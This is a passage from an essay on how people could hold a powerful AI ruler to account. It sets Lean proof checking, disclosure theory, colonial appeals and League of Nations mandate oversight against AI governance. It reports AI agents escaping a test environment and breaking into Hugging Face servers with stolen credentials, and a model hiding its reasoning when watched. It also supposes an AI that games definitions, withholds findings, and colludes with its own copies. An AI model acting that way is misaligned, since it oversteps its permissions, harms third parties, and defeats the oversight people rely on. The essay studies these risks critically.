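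They also have to check what the proof assumes and whether the checker works. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a short sham proof of the same theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. As the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains, when a program asked for one character of a text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical rules gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original. These results contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including the theorem.

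The bug lay outside the kernel, the core of Lean that checks proofs, and Lean's developers have fixed it. Anyone who asked Lean to list the sham proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one, that the compiled code was correct. Claude's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. So a reader of the 13-million-line proof can concentrate on the theorem's statement, a short list of axioms and a program that many other people use and test.

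Everyday instructions are harder to put into formal language. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn a person's request into small facts and logical rules, which a conventional program then checks. In their example, a traveller asks an AI agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking starting on the day of arrival if the trip involves a flight. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March for a flight that lands on the 16th, and the program catches the mistake.

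However, the formal rule requires only that the hotel booking not start before the flight arrives. A booking from 18 March would pass, and the proof that it followed the rule would be valid, but the traveller would arrive to find they had no room for two nights. Zhou and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary AI judges by an average of 16.6%, but they scored it against the majority verdict of three leading AI models, so a misreading shared by those models would not show up as an error.

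Mathematicians agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem long before anyone could prove it. If parliament asked an AI to prove that the AI's budget was fair to small towns, people would mostly disagree about how to define "fair" mathematically. If the AI wrote both the definition and the proof, it could choose a definition that its budget already met.

### What silence reveals

A ruler can also mislead people without saying anything false, by publishing only what makes it look good. The economist Paul Milgrom showed that sceptical readers can defeat this strategy under certain conditions.

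Suppose inspectors rate every clinic in a country as good (3), fair (2) or poor (1), with equal numbers of each. A clinic may publish its rating or keep quiet, but it can't fake one. If no clinic published, patients would assume that each was average, a 2. Good clinics would then gain by publishing. Once they did, only fair and poor clinics would be silent, and patients would lower their estimate of a silent clinic to 1.5. Fair clinics would then gain by publishing too, leaving only poor clinics silent, and patients would treat silence as a 1. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them. If the buyer always responds sensibly to what the salesman reports, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the sale.

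The proof assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Suppose instead that inspectors visit only half the clinics, chosen at random, and patients don't know which. Good and fair clinics with a rating still publish it. The silent clinics are now the poor ones with a rating and all those that inspectors never visited. There are three unvisited clinics, with an average quality of 2, for each poor one that is hiding its rating, so patients should value a silent clinic at

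$$\frac{3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1}{4} = 1.75$$

A poor clinic therefore gains 0.75 by keeping quiet. If inspectors reached only one clinic in ten, silence would be worth about 1.96, and patients would learn almost nothing from it.

People living under a very capable AI would usually be in this position, because they would not know what it had investigated. If the budget AI published nothing about how closing the maternity ward affected mothers with no car, it might have found something bad or it might never have looked. It might even have avoided looking so that it would have nothing to disclose, a tactic economists have described among sellers. The Kenyans who sued the Foreign Office in 2009 had a similar problem because they didn't know which files had reached Britain.

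A law could help by listing in advance what the AI must measure and publish, because any omission would then be a visible breach. The conference organiser does much the same when she writes down her requirements before talking to the AI. But such a list covers only what people thought to ask about.

The weaker party's attention is also limited. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts out of many, and found that the salesman may then always report the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer can conclude that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. But if an AI picked five excellent figures out of 10,000 to show the public, people could conclude little about the rest, which might be almost as good or far worse.

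Real readers also tend to be less sceptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of the game for 45 rounds. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The other guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. Guessers should have answered silence with a 1, but most consistently guessed higher, and the players who knew the number took advantage of this. Guesses improved when the researchers told players how often people had reported each number. Citizens could use similar statistics about an AI's disclosures, but someone other than the AI would have to know what it had withheld.

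Silence doesn't always mean bad news, either. Uncertainty about whether voters would admire or resent a high income can lead a politician to hold back old tax returns, but only if the politician dislikes risk, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018).

### Claims beyond testing

All these methods need a claim that is either true or false and evidence the verifier can get. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude contested judgements, which have no definite truth value, and claims whose evidence is unavailable. Many of the claims a government makes for its policies fall into one of these groups.

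When the AI says that closing the midwife's ward saved lives, it is comparing what happened with what would have happened if the ward had stayed open, which nobody can observe. Parliament could close some small wards at random, keep others open and compare the deaths. That would be a good test of the policy's average effect, but it would not settle what would have happened in the midwife's town, and many people would object to a lottery for maternity care. Long-run effects are also hard to check. If the AI predicts that a school reform will raise wages in 40 years, people can test the prediction only after a generation of children has been through the schools.

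Training an AI to be honest on questions that people can check does not guarantee that it will be honest on the rest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather, whose developers have readings for temperature, rain and wind but none for sunshine. An AI that always reports what it believes and one that always says what the developers would judge to be true could give the same answers throughout training. They would differ only when the AI knows something about the sunshine that the developers would get wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

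The theorem concerns certainty, so such training could still produce an honest AI most of the time. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the model. But the AI's good record on next year's births would not prove to the midwife that it was being honest about the lives her ward would have saved.

Some disagreements would remain even if the AI were honest and right about every fact. Suppose its budget closes a town's maternity ward. The closure saves one life a year somewhere in the country, but a hundred women a year from the town have to give birth an hour from home. The AI could prove that the budget follows from the goals parliament wrote down and the weight parliament gave each one. The townspeople could accept the proof and still think parliament had chosen the wrong weights.

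## Appeals to courts, parliaments and the public of the ruling power

Townspeople can vote against a parliament that they think chose the wrong weights, but the subjects of an empire usually had no vote in the ruling country. They, or people who took up their cause, had to persuade somebody there to act. Between 1783 and 1903, such appeals went to the British Parliament over the government of India, to the United States Supreme Court over Cherokee and Kiowa land, and to the British public over the future of what is now Botswana. Only the appeal to the British public got the subjects most of what they wanted.

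### Burke and the trial of Warren Hastings

Edmund Burke, a Whig member of Parliament, estimated that the East India Company ruled about 30 million Indians by the 1780s. In 1783 he drafted a bill to transfer control of the Company from its directors to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company's supporters objected that it held its powers under a royal charter and had paid for them.

In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, Burke accepted that the East India Company's charter was valid but argued that Parliament could still take back the power it had granted. He said that the charter, unlike Magna Carta, created power rather than limiting it. Because people are naturally equal, he argued, anyone who holds power over others must ultimately use it for their benefit. Such power is therefore a trust, and its holder must answer to someone for its use and loses it by seriously abusing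 it. The Company had to answer to Parliament, which had given it its power and had sold "our authority, not our control". Burke thought Parliament was justified in taking that power back only if the abuse was great and habitual, affected something important, and could not be cured while the Company kept its existing form.

Indians were the beneficiaries of this trust, but the trustee did not have to answer to them. Burke, who had never been to India, said that only Parliament could grasp the size of the problem. In another passage, reprinted as *Speech in Commons on India, 1783*, he complained that the young Englishmen governing India had no more social contact with its people than if they had stayed at home.

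The Commons passed the bill. George III then let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy, and the Lords rejected it, as Monaghan recounts in *In Defence of Intrinsic Human Rights* (2011). In 1784, four years before the better-remembered trial, a new government under William Pitt passed the most important reform of the period, a milder act that placed the Company under a government Board of Control.

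Burke's next target was Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal from 1772 to 1785. Much of the evidence came from Philip Francis, who had sat with Hastings on the council in Calcutta and led a majority that regularly outvoted him. The two men loathed each other, and in 1780 Hastings shot and wounded Francis in a duel. But Hastings could not dismiss him, because Parliament had appointed the council's members.

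Burke needed votes from Pitt's side of the Commons to put Hastings on trial. In 1786 the House debated whether Hastings had oppressed Chait Singh, the ruler of Benares. Pitt began his speech by commending Hastings, but halfway through he called the fine on Chait Singh "exorbitant, unjust, and tyrannical". The charge passed by 119 votes to 79. Historians have never agreed on why Pitt supported it. P. J. Marshall thought that he had judged the charge on its merits. Others have pointed out that East India Company men had helped to pay for Pitt's election victory, so defending Hastings would have looked bad. They also note that a trial would keep the opposition's best speaker busy, as it did for most of a decade.

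The trial opened in Westminster Hall in February 1788. The Lords seldom spent more than twenty days a year on it. Lord Thurlow, a friend of Hastings who presided at first, insisted on the ordinary criminal rules of evidence. Burke protested that these rules were hopeless for crimes committed in India, since he could not easily get witnesses or papers from there and Hastings refused to hand over his own. Hastings argued that Indian rulers had always held arbitrary power and that British standards did not apply to him. Burke called this "geographical morality". By April 1795, only about 30 peers felt they knew the case well enough to vote, and a majority of them acquitted Hastings on every charge.

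The Lords heard very little from Indians. In 1775 Nandakumar, a Bengali tax official, accused Hastings of taking bribes. Within months a British court in Calcutta convicted him of an old forgery and had him hanged. Anyone in Bengal considering giving evidence against a governor would have remembered the hanging. Burke regarded it as judicial murder but could not persuade the Commons to make it one of the charges against Hastings.

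The other well-known Indian contribution came from the Begums of Oudh, who wrote in support of Hastings during the trial. They were the mother and grandmother of Oudh's ruler, who owed the Company £1.4 million, and Hastings had helped him seize about £2 million from them. The Begums may have meant what they wrote, and Monaghan reports that historians still disagree about whether the money was legally theirs. But they lived in a state that depended on the Company's army, and the peers could not find out what they would have written without that dependence.

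Masani, in *The British Governor-General Who Laid the Foundations of Modern India*, defends Hastings but thinks the trial warned later governors that Parliament could call them to account. The warning had some force, because Hastings had to pay about £71,000 for his defence despite being acquitted, though the Company later gave him a loan and a pension. But it doesn't seem to have restrained his successors much. Parliament held no major debate on India for a long time afterwards, and Lord Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, conquered far more territory than Hastings had. Burke did establish the argument that a British official who mistreated Indians had broken a duty that Britain itself recognised, and later critics could use that argument without proving anything against Hastings.

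### The Cherokee and Kiowa cases

The Cherokee knew American law well. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, a newspaper in English and Cherokee, and treaties in which the United States recognised their land. When Georgia claimed authority over that land, they hired William Wirt, a former attorney general of the United States. Their first case failed in 1831 because the Supreme Court held that an Indian tribe was not a foreign state and so could not sue Georgia directly in that court.

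The Cherokee got a second chance through Samuel Worcester, a missionary who had helped to found the newspaper. Georgia had made it a crime for white people to live on Cherokee land without a state licence, and it imprisoned Worcester for refusing to get one. Because he was an American citizen with a criminal conviction, he could appeal. In March 1832, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and that only the federal government had authority to deal with the Cherokee.

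Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester in prison until the following January. The Court's term ended before it could respond, and President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the tribes moved west of the Mississippi, did nothing to help. His government then used the exclusive power the Court had just confirmed. In December 1835 its agents signed a treaty at New Echota with a minority faction of Cherokee, who gave up the whole territory. The Cherokee national council had not approved it, and the principal chief, John Ross, protested, but the Senate ratified it by a single vote. Soldiers began rounding people up in 1838. By common estimates, about 4,000 Cherokee died because of the removal.

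The Kiowa had a more specific promise. The Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867 provided that no sale of the reservation they shared with the Comanche and Apache would be valid unless three quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, said that the interpreters had misled the signers and that too few men had signed. The Interior Department told the Senate that the number appeared to fall short. Congress approved the sale anyway in 1900, and Lone Wolf sued.

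In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Lone Wolf. The justices held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe and that they had to presume Congress had acted in good faith, so they did not examine the signatures. A month earlier, they had ruled in another case that Congress could control Cherokee property without Cherokee consent.

Lone Wolf knew exactly what the treaty promised and could show from the government's own count that the government had broken it. This was better evidence than Lobengula ever had against Rudd. It did not help Lone Wolf, because the only court that could hear the case belonged to the other party to the treaty, and that court decided that the tribes' consent was not needed. The Cherokee had a favorable judgment in *Worcester*, but nobody would carry it out. Lawyers for the tribes have used the judgment ever since, sometimes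 successfully, but the people whom the army removed in 1838 did not get their land back.

### Three chiefs in Britain, 1895

In 1895 the British government was planning to hand the Bechuanaland Protectorate, now Botswana, to Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company. Three chiefs, Khama III of the Ngwato, Sebele I of the Kwena and Bathoen I of the Ngwaketse, sailed to Britain to prevent it. Two years earlier they had watched the company conquer Lobengula's neighbouring kingdom, with help from men Khama sent, so they could judge its intentions for themselves.

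The chiefs went first to Joseph Chamberlain, who had raised the Rudd Concession in Parliament in 1889 and was now colonial secretary. He told them that the government had already made promises to Rhodes and that they should come to terms with the company, and then he went on holiday.

The chiefs spent the next weeks touring the country with W. C. Willoughby of the London Missionary Society, who interpreted for them. They spoke in dozens of towns, often in chapels and to temperance societies. Khama had banned alcohol among his people and feared that the company would let traders bring it back. Many chapel-goers who had no opinion on who should administer a protectorate in southern Africa felt strongly about alcohol, and they wrote to the Colonial Office.

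When Chamberlain returned, he settled with the chiefs. Each would keep his territory under the Queen's protection and go on governing his people, with a British officer in place of the company. The government would keep out liquor. In exchange, the chiefs accepted a hut tax and gave up a strip of land along the eastern border for Rhodes's railway. Ikaneng and Montshiwa, two southern chiefs who had not made the journey, lost their territories, which the government had transferred to the company in October. They might have lost them even if they had gone, since Rhodes particularly wanted land on the border with the Transvaal, the neighbouring Boer republic.

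Rhodes wanted it for an invasion. At the end of December, Leander Starr Jameson led several hundred of the company's men from Montshiwa's territory into the Transvaal. The Boers captured them within days. The scandal forced Rhodes to resign as prime minister of the Cape, and Britain dropped the transfer of the Protectorate, including the parts that the November settlement had not covered.

It is hard to say how much the chiefs would have kept without the raid. Under the settlement, the company would have surrounded their territories and owned the railway through them, and it had been a troublesome neighbour. The chiefs won their terms in November, before anyone in Britain had heard of the raid, so the raid didn't cause the settlement, but it does explain why nobody later undid it.

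Lobengula's envoys had come back from London with little more than sound advice. The Batswana chiefs had the support of a missionary society that could fill a hall in most large towns, and they asked for something the government could easily grant.

### What the appeals depended on

In each case somebody in the ruling country had a reason to take the subjects' side. Francis wanted to ruin Hastings, and the Whigs were still angry about losing office. Worcester's two lawyers both ran against Jackson's ticket in the 1832 election. The missionary society feared for its work if Rhodes took over. Liverpool merchants whom Leopold had shut out of the Congo trade supported Morel's campaign against him. These people may have been sincere, but their own quarrels gave them a reason to persist after someone with only sympathy would have stopped.

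They could also appeal to a norm the ruler already claimed to follow. Burke appealed to his doctrine of trust, the Cherokee and Kiowa to treaties, and the Batswana to the Queen's protection. Such a norm helps less when the ruler also decides what it means, as Lone Wolf found.

Last, an official had to be willing to enforce the result, as Chamberlain eventually was and Jackson was not. This seems to matter most, because the Cherokee had determined allies and a ruling in their favour and still lost their country. Four cases are too few to settle this, though, and appeals that never found an ally in the ruling country left far fewer records, so nobody can say how often a people with all these advantages still failed.

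The drawback of allies like these is that they choose which complaints to press and how to describe them. The chiefs' British audiences, for example, heard a great deal about brandy. Burke called Hastings the "captain-general of iniquity", a description that Marshall, who knew the evidence as well as anyone, could not endorse.

### Staff who speak out

If the midwife suspected that the budget AI's forecasts were slanted against small towns, she would need someone like Francis who could see how the forecasts were made and was willing to tell others. The most likely candidates are people who work for the AI's developer.

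In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni are the first two names on the 2025 paper that urged developers to monitor models' written reasoning. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the background to the dispute was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

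OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company calling the investigation thorough. OpenAI did not say publicly what information was involved.

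The researchers say that OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he was careful to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

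An outsider can't decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared and the rules they allegedly broke. The accounts also conflict less than they first appear to, because the researchers could have broken a confidentiality policy while doing what they thought safety required, and a company can apply a genuine policy more strictly to people who cause it trouble. Developers do need some secrecy, since a description of how an AI escaped could help someone else's AI escape too.

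Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI could end these researchers' access to its models within hours. Hastings could not remove Francis from the council, because Parliament had put him there. A developer's safety staff would have similar protection if an outside body appointed them and only that body could remove them. This protection would not guarantee good judgement, as the council's meetings in Calcutta showed.

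### Regulators and rival developers

Outsiders have used safety researchers' warnings much as Burke used Francis's papers. In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pressed OpenAI in a letter about GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI had disclosed signs that the model concealed its thinking when it knew it was being watched. The office added that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face investigation, had warned that the change could make such investigations harder in future. It concluded that independent audits should be compulsory, which a senator can argue for in public but cannot order alone.

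The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over documents. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic as security incidents they had not previously disclosed drew scrutiny. On 14 October it sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The commission asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies. It planned to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

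The request for marketing material makes sense because the commission can punish unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. If a developer has advertised its AI as safe, the commission can compare the advertisement with the company's own incident reports. The company can hardly object to being judged by its own claims. Burke similarly held Britain to its own professed principles. This approach is harder to use against a company that promises little. Consumer law also offers little help with the midwife's complaint, because a budget can be unfair to small towns without deceiving any customer.

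So far the commission has asked questions but has not found anyone at fault. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead a presidential task force on superintelligence, which gives him more influence over the companies but ties the inquiry to the administration's wishes. Those wishes may change, and an appeal can also succeed against them, as when the Cherokee won their case under a president who did not want them to.

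Rival developers have commercial reasons to expose each other's faults. A company that wanted to take over the contract for the national budget could run its own AI on the published figures and show parliament where the forecasts went wrong. It might exaggerate, but parliament would at least hear about problems that the current contractor had no reason to mention. A shared norm can also help, as the dispute over Astra shows. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides had signed the 2025 paper on monitoring, written by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere. Critics could therefore accuse OpenAI of abandoning a position that its own staff had argued for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting.

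His reply suggests that if hiding a model's reasoning makes it more capable, a competitor may copy the method instead of denouncing it. Reports suggested that OpenAI had limited what outsiders could see of Astra's output for this sort of reason, though TNW notes that the company had not confirmed it. Rhodes's competitors in London attacked his concession until he offered them a share.

### If every system has the same origin

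Hastings, Francis and Burke all belonged to the British ruling class, and several of the peers who judged Hastings knew him socially. They were still divided, because each had his own career, party and grudges, and could gain from another's disgrace. Copies of a single AI model might have no such differences. If one company's model wrote the budget, audited it and drafted the opposition's questions about it, none of the copies would gain anything by exposing the others, unless the developer had deliberately trained them to compete. Giving them separate offices and job titles would make them look divided without giving them a reason to expose each other.

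Using models from several developers would help, but perhaps less than one might expect from the number of companies, because developers train on much of the same text and some train their models partly on the output of other companies' models.

The people who hear the appeal could face the same difficulty. Lone Wolf's judges belonged to the government he was suing, but they did their own reading. A judge or commission that received a million pages from a developer under investigation would want an AI to read them. If that developer had built the AI, or the AI was descended from its work, the court would be relying on one party to summarise the evidence against itself.

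Human staff and voters are valuable because they don't share the AI's origin, even where they are slower and know less. But staff can expose only what they are able to see. As AIs do more of the building and testing of other AIs, fewer people will have watched a test go wrong or read the incident report before somebody edited it. A country that wanted staff to remain able to expose problems would have to pay some people to do work that AIs could do faster, and protect them from being fired by the company whose systems they were watching.

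## Supervision by outside bodies

The Cherokee and the Batswana chiefs had to find allies in the countries that ruled them, and those allies chose which cases to take up. After the First World War, the League of Nations tried a more regular form of oversight. It placed fourteen former German and Ottoman territories under seven powers as mandates and created the Permanent Mandates Commission in Geneva to review how those powers governed.

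Under full supervision of this kind, the ruler would report what it had done, and the supervisors would question it, receive complaints from the people under its rule, and visit the places it governs. They would then publish a finding, and somebody would make the ruler act on it. The Commission did some of this work carefully, but it could not visit the territories or enforce its findings.

### The Mandates Commission

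The Commission had nine members at first and later ten. The League's Council, made up of government representatives, chose them for their expertise. Most had to come from countries without mandates, and none could hold a post that made them directly dependent on their government, according to the League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945), a handbook by one of the League's staff. These rules excluded serving officials but not retired ones. No member came from a mandated territory, and five of the first nine had been colonial governors, ministers or senior officials. Lord Lugard, who joined in 1923, had governed Nigeria.

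Each ruling power sent in a yearly report based on a long questionnaire. Hassall (2016), in *New Zealand, the League of Nations, and the Mandate over Western Samoa*, writes that New Zealand's prime minister, Gordon Coates, asked who would answer "such a silly thing", with its 500 or so questions. The Commission's chairman pressed New Zealand's representative to explain the remark. A bigger problem was that the ruling powers wrote their own reports and could leave things out. In 1921 a council of Samoan chiefs petitioned King George V for self-government. New Zealand's first report on Samoa didn't mention the petition, and the Commission's members never asked about it, possibly because they had never heard of it.

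The members then questioned a representative of the ruling power in person, often closely. They asked New Zealand why Samoa had to pay 5% interest on a loan of £100,000 and why no Samoan could sit on the Legislative Council. They also asked whether fining villagers who would not maintain the roads for free was forced labour. But nobody from Samoa was there to contradict the answers. In November 1926 Sir James Parr told the Commission that the past year had been "a most successful one from every point of view". By the end of 1927, many Samoans were refusing to cooperate with the government.

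Petitions could have corrected this picture. Anyone living in a mandate could petition the League, but only through the government they were complaining about, which could add its own comments. The Commission would not consider anonymous petitions, so people had to sign their complaints and hand them to officials who might punish them. It also rejected complaints that conflicted with the terms of the mandate, which made it hard to object to the mandate itself.

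In 1926 the Commission told the Council that it sometimes could not judge a petition without hearing the petitioner. The ruling powers all opposed hearings, saying this would turn the Commission into a court and weaken their own authority, and the Council agreed with them.

In 1925 the members had also discussed visiting Palestine, after receiving an Arab petition that they could not assess from the papers. The Swiss member said his own trip there had "entirely changed his point of view". The British member called the idea impracticable, because the ruling power would in effect be on trial. The Commission reached no decision and told the Council that it doubted it could make an adequate recommendation from documents alone. The Council asked it to judge as best it could from the documents. The Council sometimes sent commissions of inquiry to mandated territories, but mostly to settle frontier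 disputes and the like.

The Commission published its findings, usually with the minutes of its discussions. The findings were only advice to the Council, which normally accepted them and asked the ruling power to act. Britain and France had permanent seats on the Council, which usually needed a unanimous vote. Neither body had any practical way to punish a ruling power that ignored it.

### Samoa, 1928

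New Zealand took Western Samoa from Germany in 1914. Its officials handled the influenza epidemic of 1918 badly, and about 8,000 people, around a fifth of the population, died. In the 1920s the administrator, Major-General George Richardson, banished chiefs who opposed him. Samoans responded with the Mau, a mostly peaceful movement of non-cooperation, and New Zealand deported one of its leaders, the merchant Olaf Nelson, for five years.

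Nelson went to Geneva in June 1928 on behalf of 7,982 petitioners. His *Samoa at Geneva* (1928) puts the number of adult male taxpayers in Samoa at about 8,500, so roughly 94% of them had signed. The New Zealand Herald (1928) reported that the New Zealand government itself had sent the League the petition. The Commission would not hear Nelson or let him into the room, but it heard Richardson, whom the petition accused. Newton Rowe, who had sent in a petition of his own, wrote in *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods* that Lugard tried to stop the other members from giving Nelson even a private interview, but they did not agree to this.

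In its report, which Rowe's book reprints, the Commission found no substance in any important charge, condemned Nelson for acting from personal ambition, and regretted that Richardson had lacked the means to enforce the law. It trusted that the Samoans would regain confidence in the government "when they realize that they have been misled". Newspapers printed extracts before the session closed, and New Zealand asked the petitioners to accept the extracts as official. Nelson received his copy of the report on 22 September.

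The Commission had some reason to be wary of Nelson, a rich trader with a stake in the price of copra, Samoa's main export. It also had a long report from a royal commission that had spent six weeks in Samoa, though New Zealand had appointed that commission. But Nelson's business interests can hardly explain why nearly every taxpayer signed.

The historian Susan Pedersen, whose book *The Guardians* (2015) is the main modern history of the Commission, blames the members' ideas about race. In the interview *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2015), she points out that Samoa had representative institutions and near-universal literacy. Only the Spanish member, Leopoldo Palacios, saw that the Mau resembled national movements in Europe. The others assumed that agitators had misled a simple people. If she is right, a hearing might not have changed their minds, although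 a trip to Palestine had changed the Swiss member's mind.

The Commission's support for New Zealand did not end the dispute. In December 1929 New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession in Apia and killed at least eight Samoans, including one of the movement's leaders, Tupua Tamasese Lealofi. In January 1933 the League's Council still hoped that New Zealand could gradually abolish its emergency measures, according to the Manawatu Standard's *League's Mandates* (1933). New Zealand changed its policy only after its own voters elected a Labour government in 1935. The new ministers let Nelson come home and treated the Mau as a legitimate movement.

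### Whether publicity restrained the rulers

Hassall thinks the Commission's scrutiny influenced New Zealand, a young country that wanted a good reputation abroad, and made its officials more diligent. But his study covers only the years up to 1926, before the petition tested that diligence.

A famine in Rwanda, which Belgium ruled under a mandate, provides some evidence for both sides of this debate. Gallagher (2015), in a review of *The Guardians*, writes that the Commission's attention forced Belgium to provide food aid after the famine struck in 1928. But Belgium also had local leaders conscript people to grow food, and the Commission's Belgian member defended this as a native tradition. The Commission accepted this defence and congratulated itself on having brought an imperial power under control. By 1930, 40,000 people had died and another 100,000 had fled.

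In *A World Made Safe for Empire*, Greenberg emphasises how officials learned to present oppression as part of their civilising mission. He argues that the Commission could not force a government to change its policies, but that its approval gave that government legitimacy among other Europeans. The report on Samoa fits this view well, since New Zealand used it against the petitioners.

Governments took the Commission's criticism seriously enough to send senior politicians to Geneva to answer it. Gallagher notes that petitions rarely won redress but generated publicity and mobilised emigrants, and that the Commission's work made ruling an empire more burdensome. By 1929 Britain was tired of being supervised in Iraq and of paying to occupy it, so it decided to give the country formal independence while keeping military bases and control of the oil. To win the League's approval in 1932, Britain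 agreed to share the oilfields with Germany and Italy and promised protections for Iraq's minorities. Other powers therefore gained a share of the oil from the Commission's pressure, but nobody enforced the promises to Kurds and Assyrians.

Pedersen concludes that mandates were generally not governed better than colonies. In her view, the Commission mattered because it made colonial rule a subject of international debate, which weakened the case for empires. Later generations probably benefited from this more than the petitioners did.

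### What the Trusteeship Council added

After the Second World War, the United Nations replaced the mandates with trust territories and the Commission with a Trusteeship Council, which had several powers the Commission had lacked.

| | Mandates Commission | Trusteeship Council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Individual experts, many of them former colonial officials | Governments, half of which ran trust territories and half of which did not |
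| Petitions | Written, and sent through the ruling power | Written or spoken, and people could send them directly |
| Visits | None | Regular missions |
| Power to compel a ruler | None | None |

Samoan leaders petitioned again for self-government in November 1946, when they learned that New Zealand was placing them under the new system. This time three members of the Council visited Samoa in 1947 and recommended a legislature with a Samoan majority. New Zealand introduced one, and Samoa became independent in 1962, after a vote in 1961. The visit probably helped, but New Zealand had invited the mission and was already preparing reforms. A visit in 1928, when New Zealand's government was hostile, might have achieved much less.

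Spoken petitions let the Council hear people their rulers would rather have kept away. In 1955 Julius Nyerere, the leader of Tanganyika's independence movement, spoke before the Council in New York. A visiting mission had recently suggested the territory could be ready for independence in about 20 to 25 years, and Britain objected to setting any timetable. Tanganyika became independent in 1961. Colonies the Council did not supervise, such as Ghana and Nigeria, became independent at about the same time, so it is hard to give the Council much credit for the date.

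The Marshall Islands, a trust territory under the United States, show the limits of the Council's power. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands, and people there fell ill. Marshallese leaders petitioned the Council to have the tests stopped. The Council readily heard them, and the United States did not deny that the fallout had harmed people. The Council asked the United States to take precautions if it found further tests necessary, and the tests went on until 1958.

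A ruling power could also refuse supervision altogether. South Africa would not place South West Africa, now Namibia, under the Council, and in 1949 it stopped reporting on the territory to the United Nations. Namibia did not become independent until 1990, after a long war.

The Council also struggled to keep up with its work. According to United Nations records, many petitions were awaiting examination in the late 1950s. When the Council planned a tour of its Pacific territories for 1950, New Zealand's delegate doubted whether the itinerary was realistic for a trip of about three months, according to the United Nations transcript. He had been in Samoa during the 1947 visit and remembered it as exhausting. A mission that spends a week or two in each territory depends heavily on local officials to choose whom it meets.

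### Bosnia and Kosovo

At the end of the twentieth century, foreign administrators with good intentions again governed people who had not elected them. The Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, created a High Representative to oversee the peace. Two years later, at a conference in Bonn, the governments behind the agreement accepted that this official could impose laws and dismiss elected politicians who obstructed it. High Representatives removed close to 200 officials. Paddy Ashdown, a former British party leader, removed about 60 on one day in June 2004, mainly because Bosnian Serb authorities were not helping to arrest people accused of war crimes.

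In *Travails of the European Raj* (2003), Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin compared the office of the High Representative in Bosnia to British rule in India. They argued that Bosnian politicians had little reason to compromise or take responsibility while a foreigner could overrule them. The High Representative reported to the United Nations and to the governments that had appointed him, so Bosnians could not remove him.

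Defenders of the powers could point to results. Before 1998, number plates showed which side of the wartime boundary a car came from, and many people were afraid to cross. The High Representative introduced a common plate using letters that the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets share, and traffic across the boundary grew quickly. Later decrees helped refugees recover their homes. Nationalist politicians had blocked both changes and would probably have kept blocking them.

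Dismissed officials could not appeal, which is the hardest point to defend. Bosnia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that they were entitled to an effective legal remedy. The High Representative, by then Christian Schwarz-Schilling, responded in March 2007 with an order barring Bosnian authorities from setting up any procedure to review his decisions. Later that year the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a case brought by dismissed officials, because it regarded the High Representative's powers as coming from the UN Security Council.

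From June 1999, the United Nations mission in Kosovo, UNMIK, held all legislative and executive power and was immune from the local courts. An ombudsman could at first investigate complaints against the mission, but UNMIK removed itself from his jurisdiction in 2006. The same year, it created a Human Rights Advisory Panel of foreign lawyers. The panel could find that the mission had violated someone's rights and recommend a remedy, but UNMIK did not have to adopt it.

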